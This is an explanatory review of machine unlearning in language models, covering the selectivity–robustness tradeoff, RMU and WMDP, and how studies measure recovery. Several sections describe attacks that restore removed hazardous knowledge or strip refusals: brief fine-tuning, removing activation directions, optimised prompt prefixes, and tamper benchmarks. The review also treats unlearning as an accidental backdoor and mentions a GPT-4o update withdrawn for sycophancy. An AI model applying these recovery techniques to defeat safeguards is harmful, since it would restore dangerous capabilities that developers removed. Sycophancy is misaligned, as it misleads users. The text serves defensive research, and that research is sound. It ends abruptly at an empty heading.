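# The tradeoff between selectivity and robustness when removing knowledge from language models

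## What would it mean to remove knowledge both narrowly and for good?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer has some specified knowledge or ability. In a large language model, the target might be someone's private details, the text of a copyrighted book, or instructions that would help a person make a weapon. Developers want the removal to leave the model's other knowledge unchanged and to last even if somebody later trains the model to get the knowledge back. In practice, brief further training often reverses narrow removal, while removal that survives such training often damages related abilities. Researchers disagree about whether this tradeoff is inherent to neural networks or only a limitation of the methods tried so far.

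### How a language model holds a fact

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. When someone enters a prompt, the network splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that modify them. These temporary numbers are called activations, and a pattern of activations that stands for something, such as "virus" or "capital city", is called a representation. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe the weights as long-term memory and the activations as working memory.

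*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the example prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". On the usual account, early layers combine information from the tokens of the name at its last token. Components called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) then load facts about Merkel from the weights into that token's activations. Each MLP multiplies the activations by one matrix of weights, applies a function that drops weak signals, and multiplies the result by a second matrix (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The model adds the output to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Later layers extract the requested attribute, and the model outputs "German".

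Hochman and colleagues conclude that several layers must process the name before the answer becomes available, and that most facts they examined have at least one backup route through other layers. Unlike a database, the model has no single entry to delete.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. For a prompt *x* and a wanted response *y*, the standard loss is

$$\ell(y\mid x;\theta) = -\log p(y\mid x;\theta),$$

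where θ stands for all the weights and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the response. The loss is low when the response is likely. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats. Anyone who has the weights can do this. Some companies also sell it as a service on models whose weights they keep private.

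### Why refusal is not enough

Developers usually try to prevent misuse by training a model to decline dangerous requests. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, point out that this training teaches a model to stop using a capability without removing it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can tolerate this to some extent, since it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version.

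Publishing the weights takes those options away. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that a user can trivially switch off external filters and fine-tune the refusals away, and that nobody can recall the copies. They give the example of OpenAI, which reverted a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after outside testers found it excessively sycophantic, but could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b because people had downloaded it to their own machines.

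Access to fine-tuning through a company's interface creates part of the same vulnerability. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore propose in *The WMDP Benchmark* that providers remove hazardous knowledge before serving a model. If a user then gets past the model's refusals with a specially written prompt (a jailbreak), the model still lacks the knowledge.

Privacy law is an older reason to remove knowledge from models. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, a person can ask a company to delete their data, but deleting a database record does not remove it from a model that memorised it in training. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, think unlearning is most workable for privacy, because the target is a set of identifiable data points. It is much harder to define what belongs to a dangerous capability.

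### Forgetting as an optimisation problem

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a dangerous virus but keep its knowledge of vaccine science. Li and colleagues divide biology in roughly this way for WMDP, their set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They place expert virology, including reverse genetics (building viruses from genetic sequences), between harmless general biology and bioweapons. They aim to remove the expert virology, which should also remove the weapons knowledge, while keeping as much general biology as possible. Vaccine developers use reverse genetics too, so the knowledge targeted for removal includes some that vaccine science uses.

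The cleanest solution is to train the model again from the beginning without the unwanted data, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) takes as the definition of exact unlearning. The result is a filtered reference model, the standard against which researchers can judge cheaper attempts. Since a full training run costs so much, developers usually edit the model they already have. Liu and colleagues write the common objective as

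$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big].$$

The forget set *D_f* represents the knowledge to remove and here contains questions and passages about the protocol. Each comes with *y_f*, the response the developer wants instead, perhaps "I don't know". The retain set *D_r* represents the knowledge to keep and would contain vaccine papers and general text with their ordinary continuations. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the second term counts.

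Many methods drop the replacement answer and instead reverse the sign of the ordinary loss on the protocol text, so that minimising the whole expression makes the true text less and less likely. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) points out that the loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so an optimiser that keeps pushing it up can leave a model that generates nonsense. The retain term covers only a sample of what should survive, and whatever the sample misses has no protection. Many researchers therefore include a neighbour set, which *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes as data distributed much like the forget set but without the target. In the virology case, the retain data would then include papers on vaccine strains as well as encyclopedia articles about rivers.

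Raising λ protects vaccine science but weakens forgetting. Solving the problem for many values of λ gives a curve of compromises. Its best points form a Pareto frontier, where a developer can improve one aim only by giving up some of the other.

Both terms describe the model at release and don't account for further training. A model can therefore do very well on the objective and still reproduce the protocol after an afternoon of fine-tuning, so durability needs its own definitions.

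### Damage, recovery and concealment

Vaccine science and general virology are adjacent knowledge, which is legitimate knowledge close in content to the target. Selectivity is how little an edit changes anything other than the target, and disruption is the measured damage to what the model should have kept. If the edited model explains viral replication worse than before, that loss is disruption, and the edit was less selective than the developer hoped.

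A relearning attack is further training of the unlearned model that brings the removed knowledge back. The training data may be harmful, such as other protocols of the same kind, or quite innocent. There need not be an attacker, either: *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can undo unlearning by accident. Robustness is how well the removal survives relearning attacks and other attempts at recovery. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make the part about retraining precise with a recovery time,

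$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;A) = \inf\{\,t : \mathbb{E}_A[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

Here θ is the released model and θ_t is the same model after *t* steps of the attack *A*, which specifies the optimiser, the step size and the weights that may change. *L* is the average loss on the attacker's data. The formula gives the first step at which the expected loss falls to ε, the threshold for a successful attack. A model that resists one choice of *A* for thousands of steps may fail quickly under another, so anyone claiming robustness has to specify which attacks the claim covers.

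No method can be expected to remove knowledge permanently. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can only make this laborious. Even the filtered reference model, which was never trained on the protocol, could learn it through fine-tuning.

Suppression means stopping a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) traces the difference between suppression and removal to two parts of the network, the backbone that builds internal representations and the decoder that turns them into words. An edit can make the decoder insensitive to the protocol, so that the outputs don't reveal it even though the backbone's representations still contain it. Suppression and fragile removal usually occur together, but they are separate ideas, because suppressed knowledge might be very hard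 to recover, and a model might learn in minutes something it was truly ignorant of.

Entanglement is the last term, and the literature uses it in more than one sense. Liu and colleagues speak of knowledge entanglement when targets and non-targets are closely related. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses the term for the degree to which two kinds of knowledge share representations, processing pathways or weights inside the network. The second sense is more useful, because closeness of content does not determine how much two kinds of knowledge overlap in the network. One network might process the protocol and vaccine design with mostly the same weights, while another, trained differently, might use largely separate ones. Wybitul and colleagues also distinguish entanglement from localization, which concerns where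 in the weights a piece of knowledge is stored. Knowledge could be stored in a small, known set of weights that also stores something valuable.

### Two strengths of the tradeoff thesis, and its opposite

The strong form of the tradeoff thesis is that any robust removal from any network must harm adjacent knowledge. The closest published argument concerns image generators. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that robustly erasing "horse" from such a model must damage "donkey", because the two concepts occupy overlapping regions of activation space, and that the minimum damage grows with the overlap. They define robust erasure as erasure that no prompt can reverse, which leaves out further training. They grant that a concept with no overlap could in principle be erased without collateral damage. Extending their argument to the strong form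 would require showing that every capable network has this overlap.

The strong form of the tradeoff looks hard to show. Suppose a system has two separate networks, one trained only on vaccine science and the other only on the protocol, with a switch that sends each question to the right one. Deleting the second network would leave the system's knowledge of vaccine science unchanged. A defender of the strong form could still reply that this removal is not robust, since the remaining network might work out the protocol from vaccine science or learn it very quickly. That may be right, but the argument would no longer be about shared representations.

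The weak form limits the claim to networks that are trained in the ordinary way and edited afterwards. In ordinary training, all the data are mixed together and every example can change every weight, so knowledge of related subjects can become entangled. Under this version, a different kind of training could still avoid the tradeoff, either by filtering the data or by gradient routing, which lets chosen data update only chosen weights. Casper and colleagues allow for a similar view, suggesting that methods applied after training may face fundamental limits on how deeply they can remove some kinds of knowledge.

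Sondej and Yang argue nearly the reverse, that poor selectivity makes removal fragile. Their example is the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". An edit can make "Paris" less likely by cutting the link between France and Paris, or by damaging the model's grasp of what "capital" means or of the fact that "is" calls for an answer. Damaging these general concepts also harms "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which is disruption. The damage is easy to undo, because an attacker's training text is full of the same concepts and fine-tuning on it repairs them. "Paris" then returns, because the edit never cut the specific link. An edit that damages a model's general idea of a virus would fail in the same way, even against someone who fine-tunes on vaccine papers. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) extends this idea, claiming that existing methods edit exactly those shared representations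 that a fine-tuning attacker recovers.

Both sides accept that a model's knowledge of the protocol overlaps a good deal with its knowledge of vaccine science. They disagree about whether enough of the protocol knowledge is separate to be removed on its own. If very little is separate, lasting removal has to alter the shared knowledge, which damages the model's knowledge of vaccine science. If enough is separate, altering the shared knowledge is wasted effort, and edits that avoid it should both do less damage and last longer.

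Still, a method can improve both selectivity and robustness without refuting the tradeoff. A poorly designed method can be bad at both, and fixing its flaws improves both. The tradeoff thesis is that after those flaws are fixed, improving one still worsens the other.

### Where the coupling could come from

Shared representations are the most familiar possible cause of the tradeoff. The model in the virology example presumably draws on the same representations of viruses, cell culture and how to write out laboratory steps for both the protocol and vaccines, so editing them affects both. The amount of overlap depends on the model's particular weights, and a different training run could produce more or less of it.

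Changing a model's weights doesn't change which facts logically imply others, so a deleted fact may still be deducible from those that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented family. A developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the third. Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning requires that the target no longer follow from what remains, so the developer must also remove at least one harmless fact from every chain that leads to it. Barez and colleagues warn that a model could similarly recombine harmless knowledge of chemistry or programming into a capability that had been removed. An attacker could exploit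 this by asking the right questions, without fine-tuning the model.

The target would still be easy to relearn even if the weights carried no trace of it and nothing left in the model implied it. Unlike a historian, a virologist could learn an unfamiliar virology protocol in one sitting. If language models are similar, the related knowledge that the developer worked to preserve also makes relearning fast, and the only way to slow it down may be to make the model worse at virology.

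Rosati and colleagues complicate that inference by distinguishing the information a released model contains about a target from how quickly training can restore the target. That speed depends partly on how the weights are scaled, and some rescalings make gradient descent faster or slower without changing any of the model's outputs. A developer could in principle use one to slow relearning without affecting the model's knowledge of vaccine science, but an attacker with the weights could rescale them again before training.

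## How are selectivity and robustness measured together?

Unlearning methods have settings, such as the weight λ on the retain data or the number of training steps. Stronger settings usually remove more of the target knowledge but also do more damage to the rest of the model, so we can learn little about what a method can do from a result at one setting. A fair comparison has to vary the settings and record, for each one, both the damage and how much of the removed knowledge can be recovered.

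### Building a frontier

For each setting, a researcher unlearns a fresh copy of the model and measures the disruption, then runs a relearning attack on that copy and tests how much of the target knowledge it has. Each setting becomes a point on a graph, with disruption before the attack on one axis and target knowledge after the attack on the other. Lower is better on both. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one, and the points that no other point dominates form the measured Pareto frontier.

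The following example uses invented numbers. A model correctly answers 64% of questions about a dangerous subject, compared with 25% for guessing. The table shows its accuracy on these questions after unlearning with each of three methods, followed by the same attack. The columns are levels of disruption, measured in percentage points lost on a test of adjacent knowledge. Bold marks each method's published setting.

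| Method | 1 point lost | 3 points lost | 8 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 52% | **35%** |
| B | 56% | **45%** | 38% |
| C | **50%** | 43% | 40% |

At their published settings, A is the most robust, followed by B and then C, but A's setting does eight times as much damage as C's. When all three do one point of damage, the order reverses, and it is still reversed at three points. The frontier consists of C at one and three points and A at eight, and B is never the best choice. Comparing the methods at a single level of damage can also mislead, because a developer who can accept losing eight points should still pick A.

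In real comparisons, two methods can be similarly robust but differ greatly in selectivity. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tests RMU, a popular method that pushes a model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction. After an attack, the RMU model answered 49.8% of the biology questions correctly. Adding Sondej and Yang's CIR technique lowered this slightly, to 47.6%. The original model had scored 65.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. RMU alone cut that to 45.5%, while RMU with CIR cut it only to 63.7%.

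A measured frontier covers only the methods and settings researchers have tried. Even if it slopes as the tradeoff thesis predicts, a better method could still shift it.

### Which damage counts?

The cheapest measure of disruption is the loss on the retain set, ideally on examples held out from training. An average loss can hide changes, though, because some tokens may become likelier while others become less likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this cancellation. For a piece of text *x*, it compares the probabilities that the original model θ₀ and the edited model θ give to every possible next token *v*:

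$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_{\theta}) = \sum_{v} p_{\theta_0}(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(v\mid x)}{p_{\theta}(v\mid x)}.$$

The result is zero when the two models agree completely and positive otherwise, and researchers average it over many positions in ordinary text. Sondej and colleagues, who apply the same KL limit to every method on Wikipedia text, found KL less noisy than retain loss. It registers harmless changes as well as harmful ones, and it covers only the text used, so a model can match the original on encyclopedia articles about rivers after losing most of its knowledge of virology.

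An MMLU average can similarly hide a large loss in one subject. If 57 subjects counted equally and a model's score in one of them fell by 30 points, the average would drop by about half a point, which most readers would take for noise. MMLU can also be insensitive to changes that KL detects. When Sondej and colleagues ran five older methods to KL budgets between 0.003 and 0.3, a hundredfold range, the resulting models scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on MMLU, compared with 0.713 for the original model.

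Tests of adjacent knowledge measure damage where it is most likely to occur. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, divided their test material into target, adjacent and generic material. For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the adjacent questions came from MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security sections. One variant of RMU left the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) unchanged on Wikipedia text, but the model lost 54% of its accuracy on the target and 49% on the adjacent questions. Methods that ruined the model entirely lost 59% on the adjacent questions, so an edit that looked harmless by perplexity had caused most of the loss the test could detect.

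Even on adjacent knowledge, results depend on the test's format. Ataee and Triantafillou trained an unlearned model with DPO, a method that rewards preferred answers over others. The model lost only 6.6% of its accuracy on the adjacent questions, but its perplexity on adjacent text rose by a factor of about 10²⁸. It could still choose a correct option while assigning almost no probability to ordinary text on the subject. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compare twelve methods in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* and likewise conclude that multiple-choice tests miss over-forgetting. They add questions that the model has to answer in its own words.

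### How hard should the attack be?

The strength of a relearning attack depends on its data, the number of training steps, the learning rate (the size of each step) and how many combinations the tester tries. The learning rate must be high enough to change the model but not so high that it ruins it. A defence that only shifts the range of learning rates that work will look robust to anyone who tests one value. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) searched widely enough to get past a defence designed specifically to resist fine-tuning.

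Developers of defences have often tested them against attacks that are too weak. Casper and colleagues observed that defence papers report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of attack steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, cite this gap as a reason for a common test. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters activations while the model runs. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings.

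Hossain and colleagues scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They kept the highest-scoring setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. At least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. Benign fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less.

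Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving ability. Results could depend heavily on attack strength. Tuning a defence called Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack, but no configuration in that comparison got below 0.82 under the full-strength version.

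TamperBench measures whether models refuse harmful requests. Refusal is designed to suppress knowledge rather than remove it, so the results can't establish how well knowledge removal works. The benchmark's search procedure and its limit on lost ability would work just as well for testing unlearning. The limit matters because an attack can also damage a model's general ability. Without it, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that scored as harmful but had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, which would make it of little use to anyone planning harm.

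Testers can make a robustness test harder by changing the training data as well as by training longer on the same data. Fan and colleagues found that methods which push a model's output probabilities away from the original's were more robust to relearning on part of the forget set, while methods that scramble internal representations were more robust to later training on unrelated tasks. A ranking based on one kind of attack may therefore reverse under the other, and a developer who publishes weights has to plan for both.

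### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again

If the attack data contains the answer to a test question, such as which enzyme a protocol uses, any model could answer correctly after the attack, even one that had never seen the protocol before. To show that the knowledge was still in the weights, the tester has to attack with some of the forgotten facts and test on others. Deeb and Roger also require that the test facts can't be guessed from the attack facts. They checked this for a set of random birthdays by training a model that had never seen any of them, and its accuracy on the held-out birthdays reached only 31.2%.

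Separating the two sets by topic makes leakage less likely. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) did this by using two of five forgotten topics in its relearning attack. The model then answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. This is a good result for the unlearning method, but a low score could also mean that the method hides each fact separately, so retraining on some facts may not reveal the rest. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this possibility in their own test.

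Using different facts does not guarantee independence either. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a model released before TOFU, a popular set of questions about fictitious authors, and trained it on questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose substantially, although it had no forgotten knowledge of the answers to recover. Presumably the questions share patterns that help a model guess.

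Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about prompts. One published attack optimises a 100-token prefix that helps an unlearned model correctly answer about 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that those correct answers amount to roughly 1,430 bits of information and that the prefix can hold about 1,500, so it might supply the answers instead of recovering them. But this is only an upper limit on what the prefix could supply, and the attack's designers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how most of the other answers would have got into it.

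Their point that scores depend on the answer format is easier to accept. With such a prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the tester took the most probable answer letter, but 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend testing in several formats and stating an "injection budget", a limit on the information an attack may add. Fan and colleagues cite the critique and extend testing to open-ended answers, in line with the critique's second principle that tests should resemble the ways people will use the model.

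### When nothing comes back

A failed attack can also mean that the model has collapsed. Ataee and Triantafillou gave 11 unlearned models the same modest amount of relearning. Models unlearned with two versions of RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the target. A model unlearned by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, regained almost nothing. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen about a thousandfold, so it had lost much of its general language ability, and this amount of relearning was too small to restore it.

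Three other models also regained almost nothing, because the unlearning had barely changed them and they had never lost the target knowledge. If only the accuracy regained is reported, both the wrecked models and the barely changed ones score well. The final accuracy is also needed to identify the barely changed models, along with a measure of disruption to identify the wrecked ones.

Results also depend on where the knowledge came from. Many benchmarks, including TOFU, first fine-tune a model on invented facts and then ask methods to remove them. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) reported that knowledge inserted this way was more vulnerable to unlearning than knowledge from pretraining, the long initial training on general text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared real with synthetic faces and real with fictitious landmarks in models that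 handle images. In both comparisons, the models lost the inserted knowledge much faster. The suggested reason is that recently inserted facts are relatively isolated, so unlearning may only need to reverse the last round of fine-tuning, while pretrained knowledge has had far longer to become entangled with the rest of what the model knows.

Relearning tests show a similar difference between inserted and pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger found that two of three methods removed inserted birthdays fairly durably but failed on pretrained facts. Inserting knowledge can also distort measurements of selectivity. TOFU and a similar benchmark, MUSE, require fine-tuning before unlearning, and Fan and colleagues found that this fine-tuning alone substantially reduced how well models followed instructions.

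### Compared with what?

Suppose an attacker needs 300 steps to restore a virology protocol to an unlearned model. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether that is a success. If a filtered reference model, trained without the protocol, also needs about 300 steps, the edited weights give the attacker no head start. If the reference needs 5,000, they give a large one. Using the recovery time τ that Rosati and colleagues define, the comparison is a ratio,

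$$R = \frac{\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta_{\text{unlearned}};A)}{\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta_{\text{filtered}};A)},$$

with the same attack *A* and threshold ε for both models. Real removal should bring *R* close to 1. A higher value means that the edited model is harder to teach than one that never had the knowledge, which could come from an added defence or from collapse. Demanding zero recovery would fail even the filtered model.

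The reference also helps measure disruption. A model trained without expert virology may be somewhat worse at vaccine design, and that part of the loss shouldn't count against an unlearning method. *Position* (2026) states explicitly that unlearning should not suppress a capability the reference has, and that if a capability the reference lacks survives unlearning, this is a sign of remaining influence.

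In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) fine-tune both filtered and edited models on 512 passages of the removed material, keep each model's best result, and convert its loss into the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. They caution that a larger fine-tuning attack should partly restore the knowledge even in the filtered models.

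The difficulty is the compute needed for a second training run. For inserted facts, a researcher can make a reference model with little compute by repeating the short fine-tuning without the target. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports doing this for 45 combinations of model and random seed, though inserted facts are easier targets than pretrained knowledge. For pretrained knowledge, *Position* would accept a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before the target data entered training, if researchers say what the substitute leaves out. A small substitute may understate the effect of filtering, since Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

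## Why does narrowly removed knowledge usually come back?

Much of what researchers know about fragile removal comes from attacks on RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 alongside the WMDP benchmark. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used methods. RMU does little damage to average test scores, but other researchers soon reversed most of its effect by training the model on a few harmless examples.

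### How RMU works

WMDP's 4,157 questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To check whether they are a fair proxy for more dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues held back 122 especially sensitive biology questions. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. RMU's forget set for biology consists of research papers on the same subjects as the questions, and RMU never trains on the questions themselves.

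The developer makes a frozen copy of the model, picks an early layer ℓ, and draws a random direction **u** that stays fixed. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_\theta(t)-h_{\theta_0}(t)\|^2\Big],$$

where *h_θ(t)* is the activation at layer ℓ for token *t* in the model under training, and *h_θ₀(t)* is the activation in the frozen copy. The first term is lowest when every token of the forget text produces the same vector, *c***u**, whatever the text is about. The second penalises any change on the retain text. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues used layer 7, with *c* = 6.5 and λ = 1,200. They changed only the MLPs in layers 5 to 7.

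On hazardous text, the activations turn towards **u** and grow. In the larger Yi-34B, they grew sharply after about 200 training steps, while activations on ordinary biology and computing text stayed near their original size. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice, until Li and colleagues found that the method's effect came from the growth in size. The later layers receive nearly the same oversized vector for every hazardous token, so they have little information for distinguishing one question from another.

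After RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Within MMLU, virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, the level of guessing, though college biology lost only five points. RMU used Wikipedia as its retain text. Li and colleagues had also collected general biology papers, but RMU worked better without them because training on text close to the forget set tended to restore the knowledge being removed.

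The loss is low once layer 7 produces the wrong vector, even if the model's weights still store the facts. Training doesn't change the weights in any later layer, so whatever they store about viruses remains.

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask information. But RMU overwrites activations, so a probe would fail whether or not the weights still held the facts. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on cybersecurity questions recovered. They argued that a company that keeps its weights private can always unlearn just before serving the model.

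### Recovery without the answers

Fine-tuning on the forget set might teach the material again. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) therefore used text that did not contain the answers. They took the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two more versions. One used NPO, a more stable relative of gradient ascent, and the other used DPO to teach refusals, as an example of ordinary safety training. They then fine-tuned each version on 5 to 1,000 examples. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

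| | RMU | NPO | DPO refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, before the attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Biology questions, after 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| MMLU, before the attack | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully. Ten examples of permitted material could hardly contain the answers to 1,273 questions about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The RMU model had lost the least on MMLU and recovered the most, as we would expect from the tradeoff thesis. The DPO model doesn't fit this pattern, since it had lost the most on MMLU but still recovered more than the NPO model.

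The attacker's text doesn't have to be about biology. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on general web pages restored the biology scores lowered by RMU and another method, LLMU, usually within 100 steps.

Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without any training. At each layer, they computed the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on hazardous questions, then removed that direction from the unlearned model's activations as it ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, as good as the original. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that the knowledge was suppressed, because the attack changed no weights and so could not have taught the model anything.

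Deeb and Roger split their facts into attack facts for retraining and test facts for evaluation, so that retraining would not reteach the answers being tested. The facts the model had learned in pretraining included the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions with overlaps removed. For each dataset, they unlearned all the facts from Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on another 157. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, at settings that reduced retain accuracy by no more than 5%. For every method, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

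That figure slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 65%, for example, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of 57%, so the attack would still have recovered about four fifths of what the model knew beyond chance.

Deeb and Roger then made RMU harsher on the historical dates by weakening the retain term until retain accuracy fell to 25%. Retraining still recovered much of the removed knowledge, so a developer can't make removal last just by accepting more damage. This result is consistent with the tradeoff thesis, which is only that damage is necessary for lasting removal, not that it is sufficient.

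They also built a model in which they knew which layers held the facts. They trained invented birthdays into the first half of the layers, froze that half, and unlearned the birthdays by editing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. RMU also edits only some of the layers, but the layers it leaves untouched mostly come after the edited ones.

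Fine-tuning on harmless text about a related subject can also bring removed knowledge back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the answers. In one test, they took a model that had unlearned facts about several invented writers and fine-tuned it on questions that mentioned only one of a writer's books. The model then produced the title of another, "Le Petit Sultan", which nobody could have guessed. In a second test, the model recovered the name Hermione Granger after training on Harry Potter passages that never contained it. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often as unlearning moved the model further from its original state. In both tests, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on the text before unlearning it, and knowledge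 added this way may come back differently from pretrained knowledge. For WMDP, they retrained the unlearned model on paragraphs of general knowledge drawn from public articles. On one influenza question, a GPT-4 grader gave the original model's answer an 8, the unlearned model's a 1 and the retrained model's an 8.

### A trigger in place of an erasure

An attacker can train a backdoor into a model by poisoning its training data. The model then behaves normally until a trigger word appears, when it gives the output the attacker chose. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) argues that unlearning installs a backdoor by accident, with the forget set acting as the poisoned data, its words as the triggers, and RMU's random vector as the chosen output.

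If they are right, the model should also fail on a harmless question that contains one word from the forget set, and they found that it does. This would explain what happened to virology in Li and colleagues' results, since exam questions on virology use the same vocabulary as the forgotten papers. It would also explain the quick recovery, because an attacker only has to break the link between the words and the bad output to make the facts available again. Another of Łucki and colleagues' attacks fits this explanation well. They optimised a prefix on six questions to stop the RMU model from recognising hazardous text, and its accuracy on the biology questions rose to 53.9%.

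Dang and colleagues extend the account to methods such as NPO, which act on output probabilities, by asking what random noise does to the loss. For small noise *v* with mean zero and variance μ, added to the activations *z* of a forget-set example, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[\ell(y\mid z+v)\big] \approx \ell(y\mid z) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_z^2\,\ell(y\mid z)\big).$$

The trace measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around *z*. It is assumed to be positive, in which case noise raises the loss and makes the true answer less likely. However, a method could also raise the loss without adding noise, so the backdoor interpretation is better supported for RMU than for NPO.

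The theory also doesn't explain why training on general web pages reversed the unlearning, since those pages presumably contained few of the trigger words. The link must be weak enough for almost any training to disturb it, and the theory doesn't account for that. Dang and colleagues propose adding a little noise to the retain text's activations during unlearning, which makes models less sensitive to stray forget-set words. They tested this on harmless questions, not on relearning.

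### Topic or phrasing?

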